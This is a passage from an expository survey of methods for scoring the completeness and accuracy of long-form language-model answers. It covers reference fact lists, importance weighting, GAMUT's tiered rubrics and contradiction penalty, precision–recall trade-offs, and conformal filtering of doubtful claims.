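2. The second method turns the contents of the answer and the texts into questions. A language model answers each question once from the answer and once from each text, then compares the results. If the texts say that adults should take ibuprofen with food and the answer gives no reply to "How should adults take ibuprofen?", that fact is missing.
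3. The third method gives a language model the user's question, the texts and the answer in a single prompt, and asks for a list of covered facts and a list of missing ones.

The first method is slow. It requires 5,940 comparisons for an answer with 20 claims and texts with 60 relevant claims. But it can find the smallest set of facts that would make the answer complete, because adding a specific fact also covers any more general fact that follows from it.

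Dejl and colleagues checked the outputs by hand on 50 examples from WikiContradict, a dataset built around passages that conflict with each other. The first method's output was fully correct for 48% of the examples, the second's for 66% and the third's for 88%. The first method probably did worst because it compares claims without their context. The third method, which uses a single prompt, wasn't always best. On a dataset with longer texts, it sometimes missed a fact that was worded differently in the answer. Its accuracy also depended more on which language model ran it.

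The choice of method also changes the scores. Dejl and colleagues had several models answer 500 questions from Reddit, each with three web texts as background. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.83 with the single prompt and 0.71 with the question method, apparently because the question method yields smaller facts and more of them. Both scores are far above any in FactRBench's Reddit results, probably in part because these models received the same texts that later served as the standard.

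*LongRecall* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about single prompts. Its method checks one reference fact at a time. It first searches the answer for claims that share words with the fact, allowing for small spelling differences, and uses a language model to check whether any of them entails the fact. If none does, it uses a numerical measure of meaning to find claims that are worded differently, and repeats the check. Several claims can cover a fact together, but three were enough in nearly all cases.

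The researchers tested how well different methods decide whether a claim matches a reference fact. The F1 scores below are for those decisions, so they measure the matching methods rather than the answers. QAMPARI has questions with many short answers, and ExpertQA has questions from specialists in 32 fields.

| | QAMPARI | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.42 |
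| LongRecall, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The researchers took the correct verdicts from Llama-3.3-70B after finding that it agreed well with their own judgments on a small sample. In the single prompt, Gemini often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to a claim in the answer. Long lists seem to make this mistake more likely. Dejl and colleagues used newer models, and their best results for the single prompt came from a dataset with shorter texts, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Even the best method scored only 0.55 on the expert answers, where the same idea can appear in very different professional terms.

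People and models disagree about what counts as a match. One reference fact placed the town of Pittston in Luzerne County, and an answer described its location accurately without naming the county. The human annotators accepted this as a match, but the models rejected it. The models generally applied the instructions more strictly. A recall score therefore depends on both the list and how closely an answer has to match it.

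### Incomplete and circular lists

If a list leaves out important facts, the recall score can be too low or too high. Liu and colleagues mention the risk that it will be too low, which happens when an answer includes relevant facts that are missing from the list. But a list made from models' answers can also make recall too high. Suppose four chatbots answer the ibuprofen question and, like Answer B, all omit kidney disease and asthma. A list made from their answers has only the other eight of the pharmacist's facts. Answer B covers all eight, so its recall rises from 0.8 to 1.0, and the two missing warnings don't affect any model's score.

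Lists drawn from documents have the same weakness when the documents are incomplete, and these lists can also contain errors. Dejl and colleagues point out that if the background texts include misinformation, an answer loses points for leaving it out.

An incomplete list can affect the judge as well. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) describes how judge models given a reference answer tend to penalize valid answers that differ from it. Judges given a rubric are more likely to overlook anything it doesn't mention.

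Scoring can also be circular, when the same model, or a close relative, writes the list and is then scored against it. Samarinas and colleagues warn that this could inflate scores in ICAT-A, but Llama-3-70B did not appear to benefit in their results. It led GPT-4 on coverage by 3.5 points when people had supplied the topics and page labels, and by only 0.3 points when Llama models wrote the topics and matched the claims. This is weak evidence because it comes from 50 queries and four models that are now old.

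The same question arises for current systems with a more recent benchmark, GAMUT, which Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*. It contains 1,813 questions that someone wearing smart glasses might ask about what they see, such as what a dish is and how to make it. Gemini 3.1 Pro researched each question on the web and drafted a rubric with citations. A small team of trained annotators then revised the rubrics in two rounds. The finished rubrics contain about 15 checks each.

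Gemini 3.1 Pro also came first among the 14 models tested, scoring 58.7%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 57.9%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 42.6%. Omissions were much more common than errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers lacked the required content for 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the main judge too, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 regrade everything to test whether Gemini favored its own answers. Claude put all 14 models in the same order and also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.7%. This is good evidence that the judge was fair, but both judges used rubrics that Gemini had drafted. If Gemini tends to prioritize certain facts, they are more likely to appear in both its rubrics and its answers, and changing the judge would not reveal this.

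In a text-only version of the benchmark, the three Gemini models took the first three places. Even the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 59.9%. The Gemini models may simply know more about food, plants and cars. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by having another company's model draft rubrics for some of the same questions and checking whether the ranking changed, but they report no such test. It would be useful because, with the TREC nugget lists, GPT-4o and a human assessor produced very different scores for the same answer.

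### Can an open question have a list at all?

A more basic objection is that many questions have no complete list of expected facts. Dejl and colleagues accept that identifying one is practically impossible, so they measure recall only against a chosen set of texts. Two good answers to a question about the best restaurants in Tokyo might not share a single fact, so scoring both against any fixed list would be unfair to at least one of them.

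The usual reply is that a list makes explicit what an answer should include, while every other score leaves that judgment implicit. Precision doesn't penalize omissions, and F1@K gives full recall credit for any K true claims. A critic who reads the pharmacist's ten facts can object that none mentions alcohol and ask for an eleventh. Every model is also scored against the same list, so comparisons between models can be informative even if the list is imperfect.

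This reply is convincing for a short list that a knowledgeable person has read. It is much weaker for FactRBench's model-written lists, which would contain about 185,000 entries in total if no duplicates were merged. Anyone can inspect these lists, but they mostly record what four chatbots happened to mention, and nobody decided that a reader needed each fact. For these lists, a recall of 77% mainly measures similarity to other models' answers, not the share of necessary information that the reader received.

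GAMUT's rubrics partly address the objection with what Chen and colleagues call a flexible list. For a question about which dishes use a certain ingredient, the rubric might name seven dishes and require any two, so two answers that name different dishes can both pass. Naming more of the seven earns extra credit. For long lists, the rubric gives extra credit for reaching a few higher targets rather than for every item. The rubrics for 86% of the questions include flexible lists, which suggests that a list of individually required facts would have been wrong for most of them.

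The rubrics also cover strict lists, which require every item, such as the core ingredients of a dish. For a process, they check each step and, separately, the order of the steps. These checks still give credit only for content that the rubric writers anticipated. An answer that names an eighth dish gains nothing for it, even if the dish is a good example.

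## Should some facts count more than others, and errors more than omissions?

Ordinary recall gives the same score to an answer that leaves out the ulcer warning and one that leaves out the effect on fever. Ordinary precision likewise penalizes a wrong daily limit no more than a wrong date for the drug's invention. Researchers have tried to fix this by giving important facts more weight and by taking off more for an error than for an omission. GAMUT, a benchmark of questions for smart glasses, does both.

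### When the key fact is missing or wrong

Wanner and colleagues built a dataset called VITALERRORS to test whether existing metrics detect mistakes about the main point. It has 6,733 questions from six older datasets: 3,000 have a single answer, such as how many planets the solar system has, and the rest are open-ended, such as requests for a biography. GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph. It then made two altered copies of every answer, one with the most important piece of information removed and one with it made false.

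One question asks which tribe Geronimo led. The normal answer opens with a sentence identifying him as an Apache leader, then describes his resistance to US and Mexican military campaigns. The first copy omits only the opening sentence. The second copy calls him a leader of the Sioux.

On the single-answer questions, FActScore averaged 82.6% for the normal answers, 82.8% for copies without the key fact, and 76.6% for copies with a false key fact. Nugget recall was better at detecting omissions. It was 27.7% for the normal answers, 19.1% without the key fact, and 23.5% with a false one.

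The drops are small because the key fact is one of many. The normal answers made about 22 claims each, so a six-point drop in precision is a little over one claim. The drop of almost nine points in recall is about one nugget out of twelve. Recall probably fell less for the false copies because GPT-4o changed only one sentence, and the correct fact sometimes remained elsewhere in the answer. The copy that calls Geronimo a Sioux leader, for example, still places him in a band of the Chiricahua Apache.

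Wanner and colleagues propose VITAL, a set of metrics that score only the most important information. For precision, GPT-4o ranks an answer's claims by how directly they address the question and labels each one vital, okay or less important. It must ignore whether the claims are true. When the question is who wrote "I Wanna Dance with Somebody", the claims naming George Merrill and Shannon Rubicam are vital, and the claim that it is a song is less important. If an answer names Diane Warren and David Foster instead, those claims are also vital, because they are what the reader will take away. For recall, the metrics use the vital and okay labels that nuggets already have.

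Vital precision is the share of vital claims that the evidence supports, and vital recall is the share of vital nuggets that the answer covers. Two further yes-or-no metrics record whether any vital claim is unsupported and whether any vital nugget is missing.

| | Single-answer: normal | Key fact removed | Key fact false | Open-ended: normal | Key fact removed | Key fact false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
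| Vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
| Vital recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% | 40.9% | 29.9% | 37.9% |
| Flagged for an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 52.7% | 45.5% | 73.8% |
| Flagged for a missing vital nugget | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% | 87.2% | 91.2% | 88.6% |

When the key fact is false, vital precision on single-answer questions falls by 24 points, four times as much as FActScore does. Only about one claim changes under either measure, but vital precision is calculated over just four or five claims, so each has more weight. Vital recall falls by 25 points when the key fact is missing, for the same reason.

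The flags are harder to use. The first, for an unsupported vital claim, appears on nine in ten of the false answers but also on 45% of the normal ones, though some of those probably do contain mistakes. The flag for missing nuggets separates the answers poorly, since it appears on 68% of those without the key fact and 54% of those that still have it.

On open-ended questions, the VITAL metrics add little. Vital precision falls by seven points when the key fact is false, compared with five for FActScore. Wanner and colleagues explain that a biography has no obvious key fact, because birthplace, occupation and achievements all belong in it. GPT-4o therefore labelled about 11 of 29 claims and about 10 of 24 nuggets as vital. With ten vital nuggets, almost every answer misses at least one and triggers the second flag.

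Two features of the experiment may make the metrics look better than they are. First, removing the key fact usually removed other facts too. The average number of claims fell from 22 to 17 on single-answer questions and from 29 to 20 on open-ended ones, which would lower recall even if the main point had survived. Second, GPT-4o chose which information to remove or falsify and then labelled the claims by importance, so its labels probably matched its own edits, whereas a person might have picked a different fact.

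### Where the weights come from

The VITAL metrics discard everything that isn't vital. A gentler option is to keep all the facts and give each one a weight. Jafari and colleagues do this for the reference facts they extract from documents. An LLM judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it helps answer the question, and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. If a fact's ratings are $r$ and $s$, its importance is

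$$\text{importance} = \alpha \, \frac{r-1}{4} + \beta \, \frac{s-1}{4}$$

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Weighted recall is then the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of all the facts.

Suppose a judge rates the pharmacist's seven facts about limits and risks 5 on both scales, and rates the other three (pain, fever and taking it with food) 3 on both. If α and β are both 1, the seven facts weigh 2 each and the other three weigh 1 each, for a total of 17. Answer A covers only the three lighter facts, so its recall falls from 0.30 to 3/17, or 0.18. Answer B omits kidney disease and asthma, so its recall falls from 0.80 to 13/17, or 0.76.

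Jafari and colleagues also measured recall for only the most important fact and for the five most important. They conclude that models cover a few very important facts fairly reliably but do worse on the full list. If the judge rates importance correctly, the models' omissions are less serious than ordinary recall suggests.

The evidence for that is thin. The paper defines salience as how central a fact is to the topic, but the judge's instructions define it as how important the sentence is for answering the question, which is very close to relevance. Jafari and colleagues recommend combining the two ratings partly because this gives the most robust recall across models and datasets. But high recall doesn't validate a set of weights, because weights that favoured whatever chatbots tend to mention would also produce high recall.

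Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, deliberately weight each claim by how many chatbots make it, much as the Pyramid method does with people. MAD stands for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a language model play roles such as critic and scientist and argue over whether each claim is true. To set the weights, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus each answer the question, and the system merges their claims into one list. A claim gets a weight of 4 if all three models make it, 3 if two do, and 2 if only one does.

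The motivating example is a question about the largest ethnic minority in China. One answer correctly names the Zhuang but understates their population. Another names the Han, who are the country's majority. Each answer makes four claims, one of them false, so both have a precision of 0.75, even though the second gets the main point wrong.

It is unclear how the weights would fix this. A claim's weight depends on how many of the three models made it, and if the models know the subject, none of them will have called the Han a minority. Extending the scale down one step would give that claim a weight of 1, so the worst error would count least. The VITAL labels avoid the problem because they depend on what a claim is about, not on whether it is correct. The merged list, like any list made from models' answers, also gives no credit for a fact that all three models omit.

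Ning and colleagues compared their weighted F1 with human ratings. Two graduates rated answers to 50 LongFact questions, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the score (p = 0.036). The study tested nine models, and a correlation of 0.70 gives that p-value with nine data points, so the comparison is probably between model averages rather than single answers. The paper reports the correlation only for the weighted score. Ordinary F1 might have correlated just as well with the ratings, since longer and better-informed answers tend to score well on both.

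### How GAMUT builds its checks

In Chen and colleagues' GAMUT, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the annotators who revised its rubrics also sorted the parts of an answer into three tiers of importance. A correct answer must contain the Answer-Critical content, Valuable content meaningfully improves the answer, and Context is helpful background.

Each rubric starts as a structured outline, which the paper calls a meta-rubric. Every item has a tier and one of five types, and fixed rules then convert the items into a flat list of checks. The examples below come from the benchmark's rubrics for jollof rice, a West African dish, and a glazed Chinese figurine.

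| Type of item | Example | Checks it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | The dish is jollof rice | One check |
| Strict list | Core ingredients | One check per ingredient, all in the list's tier |
| Flexible list | Supporting ingredients | "At least N of these" in the list's tier, with extra credit one tier lower |
| Process | Cooking steps | One check per step and one for the order of the required steps; optional steps and the full order go one tier lower |
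| Relationship | Why a lead-based glaze runs in the kiln | One check for the related thing and one for each aspect of the connection |

A list or process can also have a check for a general pattern, such as a dish nearly always being made with some kind of red meat. About 13% of the questions have such a check.

The conversion to a list exists because LLM judges are more consistent on narrow checks than when told to weigh coverage, order and importance together. People can therefore describe a good answer in whatever form suits the question, and the judge only has to check each item. Chen and colleagues report that 98% of the questions need more than isolated facts.

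Moving extra credit down a tier keeps long lists from dominating the score. In the seven-dish example, naming any two dishes satisfies an Answer-Critical check, while the extra credit for each dish is only Valuable.

Some of the rules are more lenient than they look. The check on the order of steps requires only that the steps an answer includes be in the right sequence, so an answer that gives a single step should pass it. That answer would still fail the separate checks for the steps it left out.

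### The price of a contradiction

Many rubrics treat a wrong statement and a missing one alike. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, scores each item in a report as 1 if the report addresses it, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it either omits or contradicts it. Some items are required and others merely helpful:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{credit on required items} + \text{credit on helpful items}}{\text{number of required items} + \text{credit on helpful items}}$$

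A report that fully addresses four of five required items scores 0.80. If it also addresses three helpful items, it scores 7/8, or 0.88. Omitting a helpful item doesn't lower the score, because the item is left out of both the numerator and the denominator. But contradicting a required item lowers the score no more than omitting it does, so guessing at a required item can help a model's score and can't hurt it.

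GAMUT's judge chooses among four verdicts for each check: met, partly met, missing or contradicted. Suppose a check requires an engine's size, 269 cubic inches. "Around 270" meets it, "between 250 and 300" partly meets it, and "340" contradicts it. If $M$, $P$, $S$ and $C$ are the numbers of met, partly met, missing and contradicted checks in a tier, the tier's score is

$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

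With ten checks, an answer that meets six and leaves out four scores 6/10, or 0.60. An answer that meets eight and contradicts two scores (8 − 4)/(8 + 4), or 0.33. The second answer contains more correct information, but the more cautious first answer scores much higher.

A contradiction counts as minus 2 in the numerator and as two checks in the denominator. If an answer is otherwise perfect and the tier has $n$ checks, one omission lowers the tier's score by $1/n$ and one contradiction lowers it by $4/(n+1)$. In a tier with many checks, the first contradiction lowers the score almost four times as much as the first omission. Counting a contradiction twice in the denominator also keeps the score from falling below −1, the score of an answer that contradicts everything.

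The overall score is 0.6 times the Answer-Critical score, plus 0.3 times the Valuable score, plus 0.1 times the Context score. If a question has no checks in one tier, the others share its weight. If a typical rubric of 15 checks has six that are Answer-Critical, six Valuable and three Context, a single flaw in an otherwise perfect answer costs this many points out of 100:

| | Missing | Contradicted |
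|---|---|---|
| Answer-Critical | 10.0 | 34.3 |
| Valuable | 5.0 | 17.1 |
| Context | 3.3 | 10.0 |

Most of this seems sensible. Getting a critical fact wrong is by far the worst mistake, and leaving out some background hardly matters. But contradicting one piece of background lowers the score as much as omitting a critical fact. In a health answer, a wrong date for the discovery of ibuprofen could count as heavily as a missing ulcer warning.

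Fixed tier weights can also give individual facts too much or too little weight. Suppose a rubric puts the pharmacist's seven facts about limits and risks in the top tier, taking ibuprofen with food in the second, and pain and fever in the third. Answer B scores 0.83. Answer A covers none of the top-tier facts but gets full marks in the two lower tiers, so it scores 0.40, higher than its ordinary recall of 0.30. The advice about food is worth 0.30 because it is the only fact in the second tier, while each top-tier fact is worth less than 0.09.

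Chen and colleagues fixed the tier weights so that many minor checks could not outweigh a few critical ones. The weights do prevent that, but they have the opposite effect when there are many critical checks and few minor ones. On average, a GAMUT rubric has almost equal numbers of Answer-Critical and Valuable checks, so the problem should be milder for most questions than in this example.

### Omissions and contradictions in GAMUT's results

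The table below breaks down the scores of nine of the 14 models. The last column, which isn't part of GAMUT, adds half of the partly met checks to the met ones and ignores the tiers. It shows roughly what each model would score if a contradiction counted only as an omission.

| | GAMUT score | Met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted | Without tiers or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 55.2% | 11.5% | 29.2% | 4.1% | 61.0% |
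| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.9% | 54.9% | 12.1% | 28.5% | 4.5% | 61.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 45.3% | 13.5% | 38.6% | 2.6% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8% | 52.1% | 11.5% | 30.5% | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% | 49.2% | 12.9% | 32.6% | 5.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 39.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 4.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 29.7% | 12.6% | 54.3% | 3.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0% | 39.4% | 12.1% | 39.8% | 8.7% | 45.5% |
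| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1% | 14.2% | 9.2% | 68.3% | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Each of the 14 models had between 4 and 16 missing checks for every contradicted one. Differences in coverage therefore explain most of the differences in score, even with a heavy penalty for errors.

The penalty still changes the order of some models. Claude Opus 4.8 met fewer checks than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but contradicted half as many. Without tiers or a penalty, Opus 4.6 leads 55.7% to 52.1%. With the penalty but no tiers, Opus 4.8 leads 45.7% to 43.1%. The penalty also reverses the order of GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL 235B. Whether Opus 4.8 is an improvement on this benchmark therefore depends on how much worse an error is than an omission.

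Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 differ in the same two respects, but here the penalty is too small to reverse their order. Per 100 checks, Claude has 1.5 fewer contradictions and 9.4 more omissions than Gemini, or about six extra omissions for each contradiction avoided. By the same rough calculation without tiers, Claude would match Gemini's score only if a contradiction counted as about minus 4.6. Gemini's fuller answers are probably better for someone planning dinner, but someone choosing a dose might reasonably accept six omissions to avoid one error, particularly if the omitted facts are minor.

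Changing the judge can also affect the results. Claude produced the same ranking as Gemini, but Qwen3-VL 235B, a weaker judge, gave scores 4 to 11 points higher and ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues don't report how the ranking changes with other penalties or tier weights, although they could recalculate it from the existing verdicts without rerunning any model.

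Part of the difficulty is recognizing what the picture shows. Every model scored higher in the text-only version, which names the subject, with gains ranging from 6.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 22.3 for GPT-4o. A model that mistakes one plant for another may then fail several checks about the plant's uses and habitat, so some of the omissions and contradictions in the table probably come from wrong identifications.

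Chen and colleagues first posted the benchmark in July 2026, and newer models have since replaced several of those they tested. There seem to be no published GAMUT scores for the newer models. The balance between errors and omissions may well have changed, since it changed a lot between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

### Errors that no check covers

Gemini's contradiction rate of 4.1% is the share of checks that its answers contradict, so it includes only errors about facts on the list. It is not the share of Gemini's claims that are false. Answer B's claim about five-minute relief, for example, would not raise the rate.

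Flexible lists widen this gap. A dish outside the seven doesn't affect the score, even if the model made it up or it doesn't contain the ingredient. The benchmark's formula doesn't deduct for length either, so a model could name forty dishes, including all seven, and lose nothing for the rest.

Farrow and colleagues found this weakness in medical rubrics, and a larger penalty can't fix it. Scoring a contradiction as minus 10 would deter errors about the listed facts but leave all other errors unpenalized. It might even encourage a model to be vague about the main points, where mistakes lose many points, and to say more about side issues.

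### Who should set the weights?

The numbers in these formulas are mostly the researchers' own choices. Chen and colleagues set the tier weights so that an answer with all the critical content and nothing else would roughly pass, and they made the penalty larger than 1 so that a confident error would hurt the score more than an omission. Both aims are reasonable, but many other numbers would achieve them. A penalty of 1.5 or 4 would also penalize errors more than omissions, but it would change how confident a model should be before making a claim.

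Wanner and colleagues tried weights that decline steadily from the most important claim to the least, but left them out of the main metrics because such a strict ranking is rarely realistic. They conclude that it isn't clear where weights should come from, and that the weights would have to reflect what users want and might vary by topic. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (2026), which also gives different weights to the points a long answer should make, promises to release its weights, which would let others challenge them.

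Weighting facts by importance is subjective, but so is counting them all the same, and equal weights are usually the worse judgement. Almost nobody thinks that the claim that ibuprofen comes as a gel matters as much as the ulcer warning. A stronger objection to weighting is that a small set of weights chosen for convenience can look more scientific than it is, especially when a language model assigns the importance ratings and nobody checks them.

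The best person to set the weights is someone who knows what happens when an answer is wrong. That is a pharmacist or doctor for a question about ibuprofen, and a cook for one about jollof rice. A pharmacist or doctor can judge that omitting the ulcer warning is worse than misstating the year ibuprofen was discovered. GAMUT uses the same penalty for all ten of its subject areas, from food to vehicles, although a mistake about whether a wild berry is edible can do much more harm than a mistake about a car's horsepower.

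Experts would still need to test their choices. One simple test is to show people pairs of answers that the weighted and unweighted scores rank differently, and ask which answer they would rather have received. If people more often choose the one the weighted score ranks higher, the weights are useful. None of VITAL, GAMUT, or the work by Jafari and colleagues includes such a comparison. Ning and colleagues come closest, with their two raters.

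Until someone has done that, it makes sense to publish coverage and errors as separate numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks better than Claude Opus 4.8 if we compare only their single scores, 58.7% and 53.1%. The separate figures show that Gemini has better coverage (55.2% met, against 45.3%) but Claude has fewer errors (2.6% contradicted, against 4.1%). A hospital and a recipe website can then apply their own weights and reach different conclusions from the same test.

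Readers can't recover precision and recall from a combined score, but if the two are published separately, anyone can still combine them. A leaderboard needs a single score to rank models, since one model may have higher precision and another higher recall. A training process that rewards a model for better answers also needs a single score.

A model can lower its error figure by saying less. GPT-4o contradicted 3.4% of the checks and Gemini 3.1 Pro contradicted 4.1%, but GPT-4o said nothing about more than half of them. As a share of the checks it addressed, GPT-4o contradicted 7.4% and Gemini contradicted 5.8%, so Gemini was more accurate. Even this corrected figure leaves out errors that no check covers. Chen and colleagues give no precision scores for the same answers, so GAMUT can't show whether the models that covered more of the checklist also made more false claims outside it.

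## Does covering more ground cost accuracy?

GPT-4o had a low contradiction rate on GAMUT partly because it left out so much. Any model can trade coverage for accuracy by including only its highest-confidence claims. Covering more requires lower-confidence claims, so a given model usually loses some accuracy as its coverage grows. How much accuracy is worth losing depends on the scoring method. A model with more knowledge or access to outside sources may improve on both accuracy and coverage.

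### Which claims each score rewards

Suppose a model could make six claims in reply to a question, and their probabilities of being true are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Assume that the model has accurate estimates of these probabilities and that the reader would want any true claim. The model should then state the most likely claims first, and the only remaining choice is how many to include.

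A model that could state six claims, each less likely to be true than the ones before it, gets the highest expected precision by stating only the first, because each further claim lowers the average. It gets the highest expected recall by stating all six, because false claims don't reduce recall.

Now suppose a rule gives 1 point for a true claim and subtracts 2 for a false one. A claim with chance $p$ of being true earns $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ points on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above 2/3. Under this rule, the model should state three claims. GAMUT's penalty also enlarges the denominator, which raises the threshold slightly, to roughly 2/3 to 3/4 for answers that score between 0 and 1.

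F1@K sets a bar that moves. For an answer that makes $n$ claims, $S$ of them supported, the score below the cap is $2S/(n+K)$.

Adding a claim with chance $p$ raises the expected score when

$$\frac{2(S+p)}{n+1+K} > \frac{2S}{n+K}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > \frac{S}{n+K}.$$

The right-hand side is half the current score, so a claim helps whenever its chance of being true exceeds half of what the answer already scores. With K = 4, the model should state four claims:

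| Claims stated | Chance of the last one | Expected true claims | Precision | +1/−2 rule | F1@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | **0.950** | 0.85 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.85 | 0.925 | 1.55 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 2.65 | 0.883 | **1.95** | 0.757 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 3.25 | 0.813 | 1.75 | **0.813** |
| 5 | 0.40 | 3.65 | 0.730 | 0.95 | 0.811 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 3.85 | 0.642 | −0.45 | 0.770 |

The fifth claim only just fails. After four claims the bar is 0.406, and the fifth has a chance of 0.4.

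The table uses expected counts, so it treats an answer with four claims as having 3.25 true ones, which no real answer can have. Averaging F1@4 over every possible mix of true and false claims gives the same values for up to four claims. For five claims the average is 0.793, because a fifth true claim adds no recall, so four is still the best choice.

Until an answer reaches K true claims, adding a claim raises the expected F1@K if the claim's probability of being true is more than half the current score. That threshold is never above 0.5, so F1@K rewards every claim that is more likely true than false, and often some that are more likely false. With K = 64, all six claims are worth stating, because the threshold after five of them is only 0.05. Once the answer reaches K true claims, the threshold jumps to the answer's precision. A research team that picks a large K therefore also reduces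 the penalty for errors, perhaps without meaning to.

### Longer answers from the same model

The example assumes that a model's later claims are less reliable than its first ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* by asking the same model for answers of different lengths.

The researchers first built a checker called BAFE (Bi-level Atomic Fact Evaluation). It splits an answer into claims and compares each one with a Wikipedia page. If the page doesn't support a claim, BAFE rewrites the claim so it makes sense on its own and runs one Google search. The search catches facts recorded elsewhere. For example, the Wikipedia page on the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't list the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but the film's page does.

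Three people with full internet access checked 786 claims from biographies. BAFE agreed with their majority verdict on 89.3% of the claims, SAFE on 84.5% and FActScore on 70.0%. BAFE also took about 7 minutes and cost about 7 cents per answer, compared with 29 minutes and 49 cents for SAFE.

The researchers then had GPT-4o write about the 183 people from FActScore and about 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from around 100 words to around 500. Precision on the biographies was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

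These drops in precision are small, but the number of errors grows quickly. If the number of claims rises in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has 4.8 times as many true claims as a 100-word one and 8.6 times as many false ones. The additional claims are about 89.5% accurate, so on average they are worth including unless a false claim does more than about eight times as much harm as a true one does good.

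That assumes the additional true claims are useful. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure recall. In tests by Jafari and colleagues, Gemini made far more claims than GPT-4o-mini on LongFact but covered hardly any more of the reference facts.

Part of the drop could also come from the checker. Longer answers probably contain more obscure details, which are harder to find in a single search even when they are true. The human check measured overall agreement, so it doesn't rule this out.

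Zhao and colleagues used biographies to test three explanations for the drop. The first was that early mistakes lead to later ones, which Min and colleagues had suggested as one reason accuracy fell toward the end of a biography. The evidence is mostly against it. An unsupported claim made the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported (a correlation of about 0.1), but had almost no effect on the claims after that.

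They also planted errors in the first sentences of biographies, such as changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and then had GPT-4o continue. Across all the biographies, the planted errors lowered the precision of the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%. Precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and precision across everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%.

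The second explanation was that a model loses accuracy when it has to take into account a lot of its own text. GPT-4o wrote 100 to 500 words on each person's early life or personal life, then 200 words on their career. The precision of the career section stayed between 92.3% and 92.8% however long the first section was.

The third explanation, which the researchers call facts exhaustion, is that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably and moves on to less reliable ones. They compared 400-word answers about one part of a person's life with 400-word answers split between two parts. Both sets covered the same topics and had the same total number of words. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher for the split answers. On early life and career, for instance, it was 88.3% for the split answers and 86.0% for the single-topic ones.

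This is the best supported of the three explanations, and the six-claim example depends on it. The evidence is still indirect, because nobody checked which facts GPT-4o had learned. One of the paper's own examples fits it poorly. In a 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrongly wrote that he became chief justice of a high court in 2009. The 100-word version had dated the start of his term to February 2010, so the model hadn't run out of facts.

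The length experiment used only GPT-4o. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found that later sentences were less accurate across several models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. Newer models have more factual knowledge and may write for longer before their accuracy drops.

### Deleting the doubtful claims

Tu and colleagues also had models judge their own claims, and the models identified some of the unsupported ones. A system could therefore write a full answer first, then delete the claims the model rates as least certain.

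Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, developed a way to do this with a promised level of accuracy. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cutoff from a sample of checked examples:

1. A language model splits an answer into claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. In the most successful version, GPT-4 wrote five more answers to the same question and counted how many contained the claim.
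3. For each of a few dozen practice questions, on which people have already checked every claim, the method finds the lowest cutoff that removes all the false claims.
4. It sorts these cutoffs and picks one that is high enough for the promised share of questions. With 30 practice questions and a promise of 90%, it picks the 28th lowest.
5. In a new answer, it deletes every claim that scores below the cutoff, and a language model joins the rest into a text.

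If the new questions are like the practice ones, a filtered answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims. This is much stricter than 90% precision, because a single false claim makes even a long answer fail.

The guarantee holds on average across questions, so the filter may do worse on hard ones. The guarantee also doesn't cover completeness. An answer counts as correct even if the filter removes every claim, which is why the method can guarantee any level of accuracy, however bad the model is.

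In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims before filtering. Raising that share to about 80% required deleting around half of the claims. The deletions were spread across the biographies, most of which lost about half of their content. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by around 15 percentage points.

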